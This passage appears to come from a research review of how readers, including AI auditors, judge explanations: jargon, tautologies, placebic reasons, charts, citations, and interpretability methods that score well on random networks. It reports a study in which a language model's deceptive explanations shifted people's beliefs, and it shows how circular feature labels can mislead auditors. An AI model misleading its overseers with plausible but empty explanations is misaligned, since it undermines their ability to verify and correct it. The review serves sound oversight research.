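| Complete | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |

People gave the plain circular explanations low ratings, although nobody had told them to look for circularity. Adding jargon raised those ratings by 0.68 points. Adding it to partial or complete explanations made no reliable difference to their ratings, but replacing plain words with jargon lowered the ratings of both.

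Readers still gave circular explanations with added jargon an average rating of 3.49, below the middle of the scale and below a plain partial explanation. But the gap between complete and circular explanations fell from 1.59 points to 0.83 when both contained added jargon. This comparison is rough because different people rated the two kinds.

Participants rated circular explanations 0.48 points less comprehensible but 0.40 points more satisfying when jargon replaced plain words. An auditor may therefore know that a passage is hard to follow and still find it more satisfying than a plainly worded version.

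### How jargon seems to fill a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers can tell something is missing from a plain circular explanation, but that when the explanation contains a technical term, they assume the term stands for the missing part. Someone who reads that scented candles cause bladder cancer by "changing base excision repair" may not know what that is, but assumes it connects the candles to the cancer.

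In one experiment, researchers gave 1,014 people either two circular explanations or two complete ones, and added jargon to one explanation in each pair. The explanations covered five phenomena, including why food waste in landfills produces greenhouse gases. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and left satisfaction with complete ones unchanged, so adding it to both kinds narrowed the gap in satisfaction by about the same amount.

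The neuroscience experiments of 2015 and 2024 found no such reliable difference, perhaps because their good explanations were short and also left gaps, whereas Cruz and Lombrozo's complete explanations described every step. This is a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways.

Participants also rated each explanation for "gaps", meaning missing information that a complete explanation would need. Adding jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and had a weaker effect on complete ones.

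Readers' extra satisfaction might have been partly deserved, because base excision repair is a real process that repairs DNA, and adding it to the explanation might have told some of them something useful. To address this, Cruz and Lombrozo rearranged the letters of the technical terms for 509 new participants, so that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". People still found circular explanations with these invented words more satisfying than plain ones, and thought they had fewer gaps.

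A further experiment, with 1,012 people, presented the explanations as social media posts and found the same result. The researchers removed any word that might offer real understanding, such as "repair", so "base excision repair" became "bensatonicity". They also stopped asking how much jargon the text contained, in case the question drew attention to it.

The social media experiment gives the clearest view of how the researchers tested their account. They used a mediation test, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate factor, in this case perceived gaps. The calculation has two steps:

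- Invented jargon lowered the gap rating by 0.44 points.
- Among people who had read the same version, each point less on the gap rating went with 0.65 points more satisfaction.

Multiplying the two gives 0.44 × 0.65 ≈ 0.29 points of extra satisfaction through perceived gaps. Almost none of the effect remained beyond that, so perceived gaps could account for all of it. In the experiment with real jargon, perceived gaps accounted for 0.48 points of the gain for circular explanations, and another 0.37 points came from something else.

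The total gain was thus about 0.85 points with real terms, 0.42 with rearranged ones, and 0.29 in the social media posts, which also contained less jargon. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive, but readers may well have got something from real terms that they did not get from invented ones, perhaps a little knowledge or just a sense of having seen the word before.

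A mediation test cannot establish which rating influenced the other. The same people gave both ratings within about a minute, and someone who likes an explanation may report fewer gaps in it for that reason. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore ran further experiments, covered in a later section, that drew readers' attention to the gaps directly.

They also considered a rival account, in which jargon makes the writer look like an expert and readers are more satisfied with what experts tell them. Jargon did make the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, though more so for circular ones. If apparent expertise fully explained the effect, jargon should also have made complete explanations more satisfying, and it did not. Apparent expertise may still contribute. A company is an expert source on its own model, so an auditor might credit it with expertise even if it uses no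 jargon.

Cruz and Lombrozo do not think readers who respond to jargon are necessarily irrational. A reader may treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something other people understand. In several of the experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to seek an expert's advice before deciding whether the explanation was true. An audit firm with a specialist on staff could get that advice internally, but a policymaker reading a system card often has nobody to ask except the developer.

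The researchers expect the effect to depend on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant, so more informed or sceptical readers might respond differently. They measured readers' opinions of explanations, not their decisions. They also suggest that jargon might make up for other defects, such as weak evidence or an unspecified mechanism, but they did not test this. If it does, that would matter a great deal for interpretability, where weak evidence is probably more common than pure circularity.

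### Tautologies survive a reminder of what the words mean

An explanation can be empty even if the reader has seen every word in it before. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, used mostly real words that students might know. One explanation was that alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen, which means a substance that promotes cancer. They compared such hidden tautologies with open ones ("because it is a substance that promotes cancer") and with real explanations (alcohol's metabolic products damage the DNA in cells).

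They wrote 24 sets of this kind, on biology, chemistry, social science and language, and tested them on 50 students in Chile and 51 in Russia. The table gives their estimated average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Students | Open tautology | Hidden tautology | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.23 | 4.11 | 5.51 |
| Russia | 2.67 | 4.54 | 5.52 |

Both groups rated hidden tautologies above open ones but below real explanations. In Russia, the hidden tautologies scored about two-thirds of the way from an open tautology to a real explanation, and in Chile about two-fifths. The students gave the hidden tautologies a good deal of credit even though they contained no more information than the open ones.

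After giving their ratings, the students took a multiple-choice quiz on the words' definitions. Those who knew a word's definition did not rate its tautology reliably differently from those who did not, and the estimated effect of knowing it was positive in one country and negative in the other. This result is weak. Aslanov and Guerra calculate that samples of this size had only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed. They conclude that any effect of knowledge is probably too small to matter, but their data cannot rule out a moderate one.

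Students may also know a definition without thinking of it while they read. *Tautological formal explanations are satisfactory regardless of prior knowledge* describes two experiments that tested whether reminders would help. In one, participants answered a question about the definition of a word such as "ion" immediately before rating an explanation that used it. In the other, the researchers gave participants the definition. In both, people still rated "This atom possesses an electric charge because it is an ion" above a version that replaced "ion" with "electrically charged atom".

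These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a glossary will protect policymakers. A glossary tells the reader what a "refusal trigger" is, but the reader still has to put the definition back into the sentence and see that nothing remains. (Feature labels can be circular in a similar way, which a later section discusses.)

Circularity can also be harder to notice when an explanation repeats a claim at a different scientific level. Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, wrote one-sentence explanations of four systems: the pupil of the eye, vocal cords, a refrigerator and a liquid crystal display. In the plain circular version, vocal cords change pitch by making the voice sound higher or lower, while in the physics version they change the frequency of vibrations in the air. Pitch is the frequency of those vibrations, so the physics version explains no more than the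 plain one. A real explanation would mention the throat muscles that stretch and shorten the cords.

The 260 participants rated how much insight each sentence gave them, from 0 to 100. Compared with plain circular sentences, real explanations scored about 19.5 points higher and circular sentences in terms of physics scored about 12 points higher. Physics vocabulary alone therefore produced roughly 60% of the gain from a real explanation. In participants' first ratings, made before they had other sentences to compare, the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the physics sentences and the real explanations.

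The equivalent for a language model would be the explanation that "the assistant refuses by assigning high probability to words that begin a refusal." This is true, but it only restates that the model refuses, because the model writes by choosing probable next words.

Meyer and Keil argue that such a sentence can still be useful because readers can learn from it at what level to look for a mechanism. In a second study, 89 people rated some of the same sentences, and those who found a sentence insightful also tended to think it would help them search for more information and narrow down the possible mechanisms. People who said they already knew the content found the sentences about as insightful as others did, which suggests that unfamiliar jargon isn't the only appeal. But few participants reported that knowledge, and they did so after reading the sentences, so they may have misremembered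 what they knew beforehand.

The argument has some force for an auditor, who could sensibly respond to the sentence about probabilities by asking what raised them. Meyer and Keil acknowledge that such a sentence can also lead people to investigate the wrong thing. A refrigerator does cool air by slowing the movement of air particles, but studying individual particles is a poor way to learn how a refrigerator works. The sentence can help an auditor decide what to investigate next, but an auditor who treats it as the answer will stop too soon.

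### Reasons that give no information

In the classic experiment on empty reasons, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a library copying machine and asked to go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) recounts the results for a small request of five pages. With no reason, 60% of people agreed. With a real reason, that the researcher was in a rush, 94% agreed. With the placebic reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a copying machine, 93% agreed.

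When the request was larger, at 20 pages, the empty reason no longer worked as well as the real one. People seem to examine a reason more closely when agreeing will inconvenience them. Compliance also doesn't prove belief, since someone who lets a stranger copy five pages may think the reason silly but not worth an argument.

Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Their 30 participants in Germany, all with a background in information technology, used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw real ones. One placebic explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version described how the algorithm calculated calorie needs and used them to make a plan.

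Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The median answer to whether the app's explanations had made the algorithm more understandable was 1 in the group without explanations, 4 in the placebic group and 5 in the real group. The medians for "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" were 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The placebic and real groups had identical medians on the other trust questions.

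Meal choices also differed. The app recommended salad for lunch, and nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups. An empty explanation may therefore have led some people to override the one preference they knew about.

The study had ten people in each group and no significance tests, so it is only a first indication. One of the placebic texts said that following the recommendation would give "the best result" because the algorithm had calculated it. That promise is more than an empty reason and could account for some of the salad choices. Some of the real explanations were hardly more informative than the placebic ones, which would also make the two groups look alike. Eiband and colleagues chose a low-risk task to match the small request at the copying machine, and suggested testing high-risk decisions, such as medical ones, next.

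A later study, *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), gave people explanations with plenty of content, none of which came from the model. The 80 participants listened to extracts from ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time, and could change their guesses. Half of the participants also read an explanation of each prediction. For each explanation, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT write as if that line had determined the prediction.

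The explanations did not make people more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Both groups switched in only about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Ten people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven who had explanations. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those with explanations reported slightly more trust (median −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). None of these differences was statistically significant.

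The researchers had told participants that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Some explanations nevertheless mentioned the singer's delivery or the song's tempo, which the AI had no access to. None of the 23 people who left written comments pointed this out. Most of them found the explanations at least somewhat plausible, although five of those added that the AI had too little information to judge. One person noticed that explanations that seemed plausible individually contradicted one another.

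An auditor could look for both clues by comparing an explanation with what the model had access to and by reading explanations of similar cases together. But no group in Spillner and colleagues' study saw genuine explanations, so the study can't show whether people would have distinguished them from the baseless ones.

### When readers do object

In some experiments, readers have penalised bad explanations heavily. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students the output of a simulated program that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. Some students also saw red boxes marking the parts of the picture that the program had supposedly used. The boxes lay over features such as eyes, ears and snouts in the meaningful version, and over background trees or nondescript patches of fur in the meaningless version.

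The program was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the rest. After 40 photographs, the students predicted how it would do on 50 new ones and estimated its accuracy. Students shown meaningless boxes expected it to make more mistakes than they had seen it make. Students shown meaningful boxes gave much the same estimates as those shown none, so good-looking explanations did not give students unjustified confidence in the program here.

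The students judged whether the boxes were plausible, but an auditor needs to know whether they are faithful to what the program used. Nourani and colleagues point out that a program might rely on a patch of grass, in which case a box over the grass would be accurate. The image models that relied on fishermen's fingers are a real example.

The students' reaction is understandable, since a program that relies on background grass may fail when the background changes. But that failure would appear in new kinds of photographs, and the students lowered their estimates for more photographs of the same kind. An auditor in that position needs to judge separately whether the company has described the model correctly and whether the model is a good one.

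In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested logical validity more directly. Their 589 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each one true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their ratings. Some saw only the label, while others also read an explanation the researchers had generated with GPT-3, a model several generations old.

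The researchers broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion and judged whether the conclusion followed. They called an explanation invalid if it only appeared to support its claim. They did not tell participants which explanations were invalid.

Wrong labels misled people even without an explanation, raising belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones did. But people found logically invalid explanations less credible and were misled less by them.

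Readers are therefore somewhat sensitive to bad logic, even when nobody has asked them to look for it. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise invalid arguments could make them harder to deceive. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines and may have differed in ways other than logic. People who did better on a short test of careful thinking were also not reliably better at resisting deceptive explanations.

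Checking the logic also catches only some bad explanations. The deceptive explanations that did the most damage were logically valid, with false conclusions that followed from their premises. If a company has misread its own measurements, its report to an auditor may have this form. The auditor would have to question the premises, usually by asking for the experiment behind them.

### What makes emptiness visible

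Almost anyone can see that an explanation is circular when it repeats the question in the same plain words. Meyer and Keil cite experiments in which even three-year-olds preferred explanations that were not circular. Repetition in different words is harder to spot, because the reader has to replace "carcinogen" with its definition, or turn a frequency back into a pitch, and then compare the two halves of the sentence. The experiments with reminders suggest that giving people the knowledge is not enough to make them do this. They may also need a reason to be suspicious, though no experiment described here varied suspicion and knowledge separately.

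Readers are also more likely to notice an empty explanation when they already have an expectation of their own. The students looking at cats and dogs knew which parts of an animal matter, so a box around a tree immediately looked wrong. The Eurovision participants had already made up their minds about each song, which may be why the baseless explanations swayed so few of them. Readers of the scented-candle explanation had no such expectation, and an auditor reading about a model's internals is usually in the same position. Few people have any prior idea of which components should be active when an assistant refuses a question, so whichever ones the company names will seem as reasonable as any others.

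If the copying-machine result carries over, the burden of agreeing also matters, but it is hard to say whether an audit is more like the small request or the large one. A mistaken approval could have serious consequences, which makes an audit resemble the large request. But accepting any single sentence in a long report takes the auditor no effort, while challenging it means another meeting and perhaps another visit to the developer's premises.

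Suppose the company explains the refusal by reporting that the assistant's "harm-avoidance circuit" was active. If its researchers gave the circuit that name because it is active when the assistant refuses, the explanation is circular. The auditor could discover this by asking how the circuit got its name, but has little reason to ask because the explanation is logically valid, repeats no plain words, and concerns something about which the auditor has no prior expectations for it to contradict.

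## How do charts, numbers, citations and tone change credibility?

An auditor who sees nothing suspicious in the name "harm-avoidance circuit" can still judge the explanation by the rest of the page, which may include a coloured picture of the model's layers, a bar chart, an equation, some references and text in a calm technical tone. Researchers have tested each of these elements, though mostly on material other than explanations of a model's internals.

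Pictures have been studied the longest, and the evidence now suggests that they have very little effect on credibility. There is better evidence that citations raise trust, but it comes from few experiments, and there is little evidence on graphs and equations. The most consistent finding is that people often feel a format has made a model clear to them when tests show that it hasn't. Almost all the participants were students or members of the public, so none of these findings transfer directly to auditors.

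### Pictures of the brain

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, reported that students rated the scientific reasoning in short articles higher when the articles came with a brain scan than when they came with a bar chart or no picture. The articles' conclusions did not follow from their data. One was titled "Watching TV is Related to Math Ability", according to Neuroscience For Kids' *Brain Scans Make Data More Believable* (2008). The study included almost 400 students across three experiments, with consistent results, according to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*.

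Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on the persuasive effect of brain images and failed. They then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people to test whether the effect existed. After combining their results with the original data, they concluded that a brain image had little or no influence. A post by Neurocritic (2012) quotes a review by Farah and Hook, which mentions three more experiments of their own, with 988 people, that also found no effect.

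*Fooled By the Brain* (Schweitzer, Baker and Risko, 2013) found that brain images had no effect in four experiments but had an advantage in a fifth, where people could compare them directly with other graphics of brain data. Readers of a system card usually see one graphic for each finding, so they have nothing to compare it with. An auditor who reads reports from two developers, one with much more impressive graphics, is in a situation closer to that of the participants in the fifth experiment.

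A sentence about the brain makes a bad explanation more satisfying, but a picture of the brain does not. BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) suggests that the picture had no effect in the replications because the article already contained persuasive neuroscience language. If so, a heat map of a model's activations would add little credibility to a report that already mentions "internal analysis", but nobody has tested this.

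The brain scans were also decorative. A circuit diagram contains causal claims that a reader has to judge along with the look of the page. The failed replications are therefore better evidence about an ornamental heat map than about a diagram on which the company's argument depends.

### Graphs and equations

Tal and Wansink (2014) reported in *Blinded with Science* that people had more faith in a medicine when its description included a simple graph, and suggested that the graph worked by looking scientific rather than by making the information clearer. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) ran four replications with a total of 623 people in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*. They found that text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less persuasive, although the graph may have slightly helped people understand how well the medicine worked.

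The original study also deserves less weight because Cornell University concluded in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting research data. There is therefore little evidence that graphs persuade people merely because they are graphs.

*The Nonsense Math Effect* (Eriksson, 2012) is the best-known evidence on equations. Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence with an equation to one of the abstracts. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in context. People tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, though those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not.

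This experiment is closer to an audit than most of the others here, because its readers were well educated and were judging research. But one experiment with two abstracts is weak support, and later evidence on equations in AI explanations is mixed, as the study by Fan and colleagues below shows.

### Citations that few people check

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were at most three sentences long. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 saw links that the researchers had taken at random from other participants' questions.

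Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and people had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about one in ten, so for the rest they were responding to the number without having seen the address.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they didn't trust answers with five citations more than answers with one. They trusted answers less when the citations were random instead of relevant. People could only tell the difference by checking the citations, so the drop in trust presumably came from the people who did, about 42% of those shown citations, who checked at least once. Someone who found an irrelevant link may have distrusted later answers too.

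It is less clear whether a random citation is better than none. Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that trust rose even when citations were random, but the one direct comparison they report covers only random citations that people had checked. Those answers scored 7.55 on average, against 7.73 for answers without citations, which is not a significant difference. Random citations therefore don't seem to increase trust once readers have checked them.

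People who checked the citations also reported lower trust in general, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or low trust led them to check. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

Even the relevant citations did not show where ChatGPT's answer came from, because the researchers found them with a web search after the answer was written. References in an interpretability report can have the same weakness. A company might cite a sound paper on its method of extracting features, and a reader might take the citation as support for labeling a feature "violence toward people", though the paper never mentions that label. An auditor will probably check more than one reference in ten, but a policymaker reading a system card between meetings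 may not.

### Evidence, tone and layout in AI explanations

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) varied the reasoning, type of evidence, tone and layout of an AI's explanations in one study. Their 205 participants, from a US university and Mechanical Turk, each saw 40 exam questions with the AI's answer and a short explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

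People said they had relied on the explanation about 65% of the time, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The last column of the table shows discrimination, the gap in trust between right and wrong answers.

| Answers | Trust when right | Trust when wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader relied on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | 0.06 |
| Reader relied on prior knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | 1.29 |
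| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | 1.29 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | 1.03 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | −0.34 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | −0.51 |

In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. They did the same on hard questions, by 0.20 points. They did much better when they could follow the logic or already knew something about the subject. Readers of interpretability findings usually have neither advantage, so their situation is closer to the cases where people did worst.

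The 0.06 figure needs careful interpretation because participants sorted themselves into the first two rows. Someone who spotted a mistake would naturally say they had used their own knowledge, which leaves the first row with people who had spotted no mistakes. Over all the questions, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones on a seven-point scale, so people could tell them apart to some extent, but not well.

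Fan and colleagues found that references and statistics earned more trust than other types of evidence in nearly every subject. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' result, but Fan and colleagues treated references and statistics as one category, so the effects of the two can't be separated. In the bar-exam study, accuracy statistics alone did not significantly raise trust. The evidence that numbers raise trust is therefore weaker than the evidence that citations do.

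In mathematics and logic, where readers might expect equations, they did about as well as references and statistics. When Fan and colleagues ranked every combination of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout by how well it kept up trust in wrong answers, equations appeared in five of the top ten combinations and all of the bottom ten. Whether equations impress readers or put them off may depend on the setting. Chance probably also explains some of the ranking, because there were 126 possible combinations and only about 65 ratings for each.

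A neutral tone earned more trust than flattery or sympathy in most subjects, with smaller differences in business and politics. Layout mattered little except in mathematics and logic, where visual emphasis raised trust. The weak effect of layout is consistent with the failed attempts to replicate the brain-scan findings.

Fan and colleagues describe the most persuasive style as resembling expert communication. System cards usually have this style, with a neutral tone, statistics and references, whether or not their findings are sound. An auditor therefore can't treat the style as evidence for or against the findings. However, the study's participants were not professionals, and they reported their trust instead of making a decision. The explanations also argued for exam answers instead of describing the computation that produced them.

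### Credit decisions and the missing £280,000

The largest experiment on formats measured whether 8,860 adults caught an algorithm's errors in credit decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues ran it for the Financial Conduct Authority, the United Kingdom's financial regulator, and reported it in *Credit where credit is due* (2025). Each participant saw five credit applications and the algorithm's decision on each. Participants knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for each decision they correctly accepted or challenged.

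Two decisions were right and three were wrong. In one of the wrong decisions, the algorithm used a debt-collection record that did not match the applicant's profile, so a careful reader could find the error by comparing the two. In another, the algorithm rejected someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of a debt-collection account. In the third, it ignored relevant facts about the applicant, including an income of £280,000. The last two errors were in the algorithm's logic, and participants had to use their own judgment to see them.

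Everyone saw the applicant's profile and one of four explanations:

- The data version listed every input available to the algorithm, its source and the average for past applicants. It did not say how the algorithm used them.
- The features version listed only the inputs that the algorithm considered, with their importance and whether each helped or hurt the application.
- The combined version added sources and averages to the features version.
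- The rule version added the exact decision rule to the combined version.

The table shows how the data version performed and how far the others differed from it, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Data | Features | Combined | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Caught overreliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Caught the failure to use relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
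| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic caught fewer errors in it, yet were more confident and more satisfied with the information. More than 90% of people in every group accepted the two correct decisions, so the extra information did not make up for the missed errors by improving accuracy on those decisions.

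The rule's effect is the clearest result, because the combined and rule versions were otherwise identical. Adding the rule cut detection of the overreliance error from 71% to 59%, and of the ignored facts from 36% to 31%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people given the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether the rule was any good, though the experiment did not test this directly.

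Something similar could happen with the frozen server. Suppose the company tells the auditor that the assistant refuses whenever its "violence toward people" feature reads above 7, and that it read 8.3 here. The auditor can confirm that 8.3 is more than 7 and that the assistant refused. This feels like verification, but it doesn't show whether the feature responds to violence or whether a reading above 7 is a sensible reason to refuse.

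Some of the differences between the other versions may have a simpler cause. Only the data version listed inputs the algorithm did not consider, which may have reminded people of what was missing. The two errors of logic were also partly a matter of opinion. The researchers counted a rejection as wrong if their simplified model, built from credit files, predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. But a cautious lender might still reject such an applicant over a recent debt-collection account.

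All four explanations were tables in plain language, so the experiment shows the effect of content, not of visual design. The data version scored lowest on sufficiency and confidence, but people judged most accurately overall when they used it, so a survey of readers would be a poor way to choose a format.

### Formats that feel clearer than they are

Earlier and smaller studies had found similar gaps between how well people thought they understood a model and how well they actually understood it. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. One group received no explanation. A second received Shapley values, SHAP's scores for how much each fact counted for or against the application. A third saw a transparent points system that anyone could add up. A fourth read "what if"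 statements about which loan amount or duration would have changed the decision.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they could change the outcome and predict other decisions. They then answered two test questions on each ability.

| Explanation | Changing the outcome: felt | Tested (of 2) | Predicting: felt | Tested (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
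| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| "What if" statements | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

Shapley values made people feel better at predicting decisions and changing outcomes, but didn't reliably make them better at either. The "what if" statements helped people change the outcome. They also made people feel better at predicting other decisions, but these people did worse at it than people given no explanation. The points system raised both felt and tested ability, so a sense of clarity can be accurate, but nobody can reduce a large language model to a points system.

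Shapley values did help with one task, judging whether particular facts had counted for or against the applicant. In John-Mathews's study, people shown Shapley values gave 1.52 correct answers out of 2 on this task, more than any other group. Shapley values show this directly, but they don't show what would happen if a fact changed. Surprisingly, one correct answer about such changes was that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. The study asked only two questions for each ability, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

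In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked 107 online participants to rate, at several stages, how well they understood an AI. Participants saw a spreadsheet of loan applications with the AI's estimate of each applicant's risk of default, and first rated their understanding at an average of 4.33 out of 7. When the researchers coloured each cell by its Shapley value, the average rose to 4.75.

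The participants then explained in writing how the AI worked and tried to predict its output in eight cases. They got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Their rating of their own understanding barely changed during either task and fell to 3.64 only after they saw their results.

In a second group of 40, a moderator supervised each person over a video call. These people spent much longer on each task, and their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they wrote their explanations. Making people think carefully may therefore reveal some of the gap before any results come in. Their test scores were hardly better, at 2.85 out of 8.

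People can also read a chart correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people in the United Kingdom explanations of simple models that predicted disease risk. The explanations were a bar chart of how important each medical measurement was to the model overall, a map of how the prediction for one person changed as two measurements varied, a "what if" statement, and the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree.

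For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". They could check only one of the two against the explanation. With the bar chart, a statement they could check was that glucose was the most important factor. One they could not check was that raising a person's insulin and body-mass index would raise the predicted risk. The right answer to that one was "cannot infer", because a bar for importance doesn't show whether a high value increases or reduces the risk.

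On the statements that could be settled, people were right 85% of the time with the map and 68% with the bar chart, but only 53% with the "what if" statement and 50% with the model itself. On the statements that could not be settled, people recognised the limits of the "what if" statement most often, but only 39% of the time. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who drew the unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't. There was no reliable difference in confidence with the map or the "what if" statement.

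Some of that confidence gap may arise because answering "cannot infer" can feel like admitting ignorance, so people who choose it may report less confidence even when they are right. The four explanations also needed different test statements, so comparisons between them are rough. But all four were completely faithful to the models, so the mistakes came from how people read them.

### Why understanding and overconfidence rise together

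A good chart teaches the reader something. In the credit experiment, 67% of people with the data version could identify the most important input, and the other versions raised this by 16 to 18 percentage points. But readers can carry their confidence over to questions the chart doesn't answer. The bar chart shows which measurement matters most but not which way it pushes the prediction, and nothing on it indicates this limit.

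A format that is hard to read may partly protect people from overinterpreting it. Someone struggling with an equation knows they are struggling and is less likely to draw further conclusions from it. This would explain why Xuan and colleagues found that the two formats people read best were also easy to overinterpret. No experiment here varied only how easy the same content was to read, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

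Chromik and colleagues connect the problem to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. One proposed cause is that people who can name a system's main parts mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Another is that people rarely know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't tell how much their own leaves out.

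Both causes apply to labelled features and circuit diagrams. An auditor who can point to the boxes for "violence toward people" and "harmful request" can give a fluent account of the refusal, and may feel that they understand it. A reader survey would record that feeling, but not whether the auditor could predict what the assistant would do if the user wrote "terminate" instead of "kill".

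## Can a finding about a model's internals look sound and explain little?

Both the researchers who draw a circuit diagram and its readers can overestimate how much it explains. Several common methods give clear, high-scoring results even on networks that have learned nothing, and a finished report on a real model can look the same. Researchers know this from testing the methods, mostly on small open models. They have studied how readers respond much less.

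### Tidy results from untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had compared many small regions without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some matched by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has a similar problem with deeper causes.

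They demonstrate it on BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. When they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this randomized network, several broad patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. A probe (a small program trained to read a property off the activations) could partly tell positive reviews from negative ones.

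Chance explains some of this. At the usual statistical threshold, about one unrelated pattern in 20 will seem to match. A random network also scrambles words without erasing them, so the probe can probably pick up traces of "wonderful" or "dreadful". The probe has then learned about film reviews, not about the network. Similarly, if a company reports that a probe detected harmful intent in a model's activations, an auditor can't tell from that result whether the model uses the information.

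Researchers have run this kind of check since at least 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a model's decision. Méloux and colleagues recount that the maps could still look plausible after the researchers had randomised the model's weights.

The main recent tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature. A person or a language model then reads the passages that activate the entry and labels it.

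Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. To score a feature's label, they marked words in new passages and had a language model judge, from the label alone, whether the right words were marked. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance in a control where each word was represented by different random numbers every time it appeared, so the scoring did work.

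A label can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one word or a few. "Active on the word 'kill'" would describe such a feature correctly and score well, but the word was already in the input. In later layers, features became less tied to single words in the trained models but not in the random copies. The scores missed this difference, though they separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

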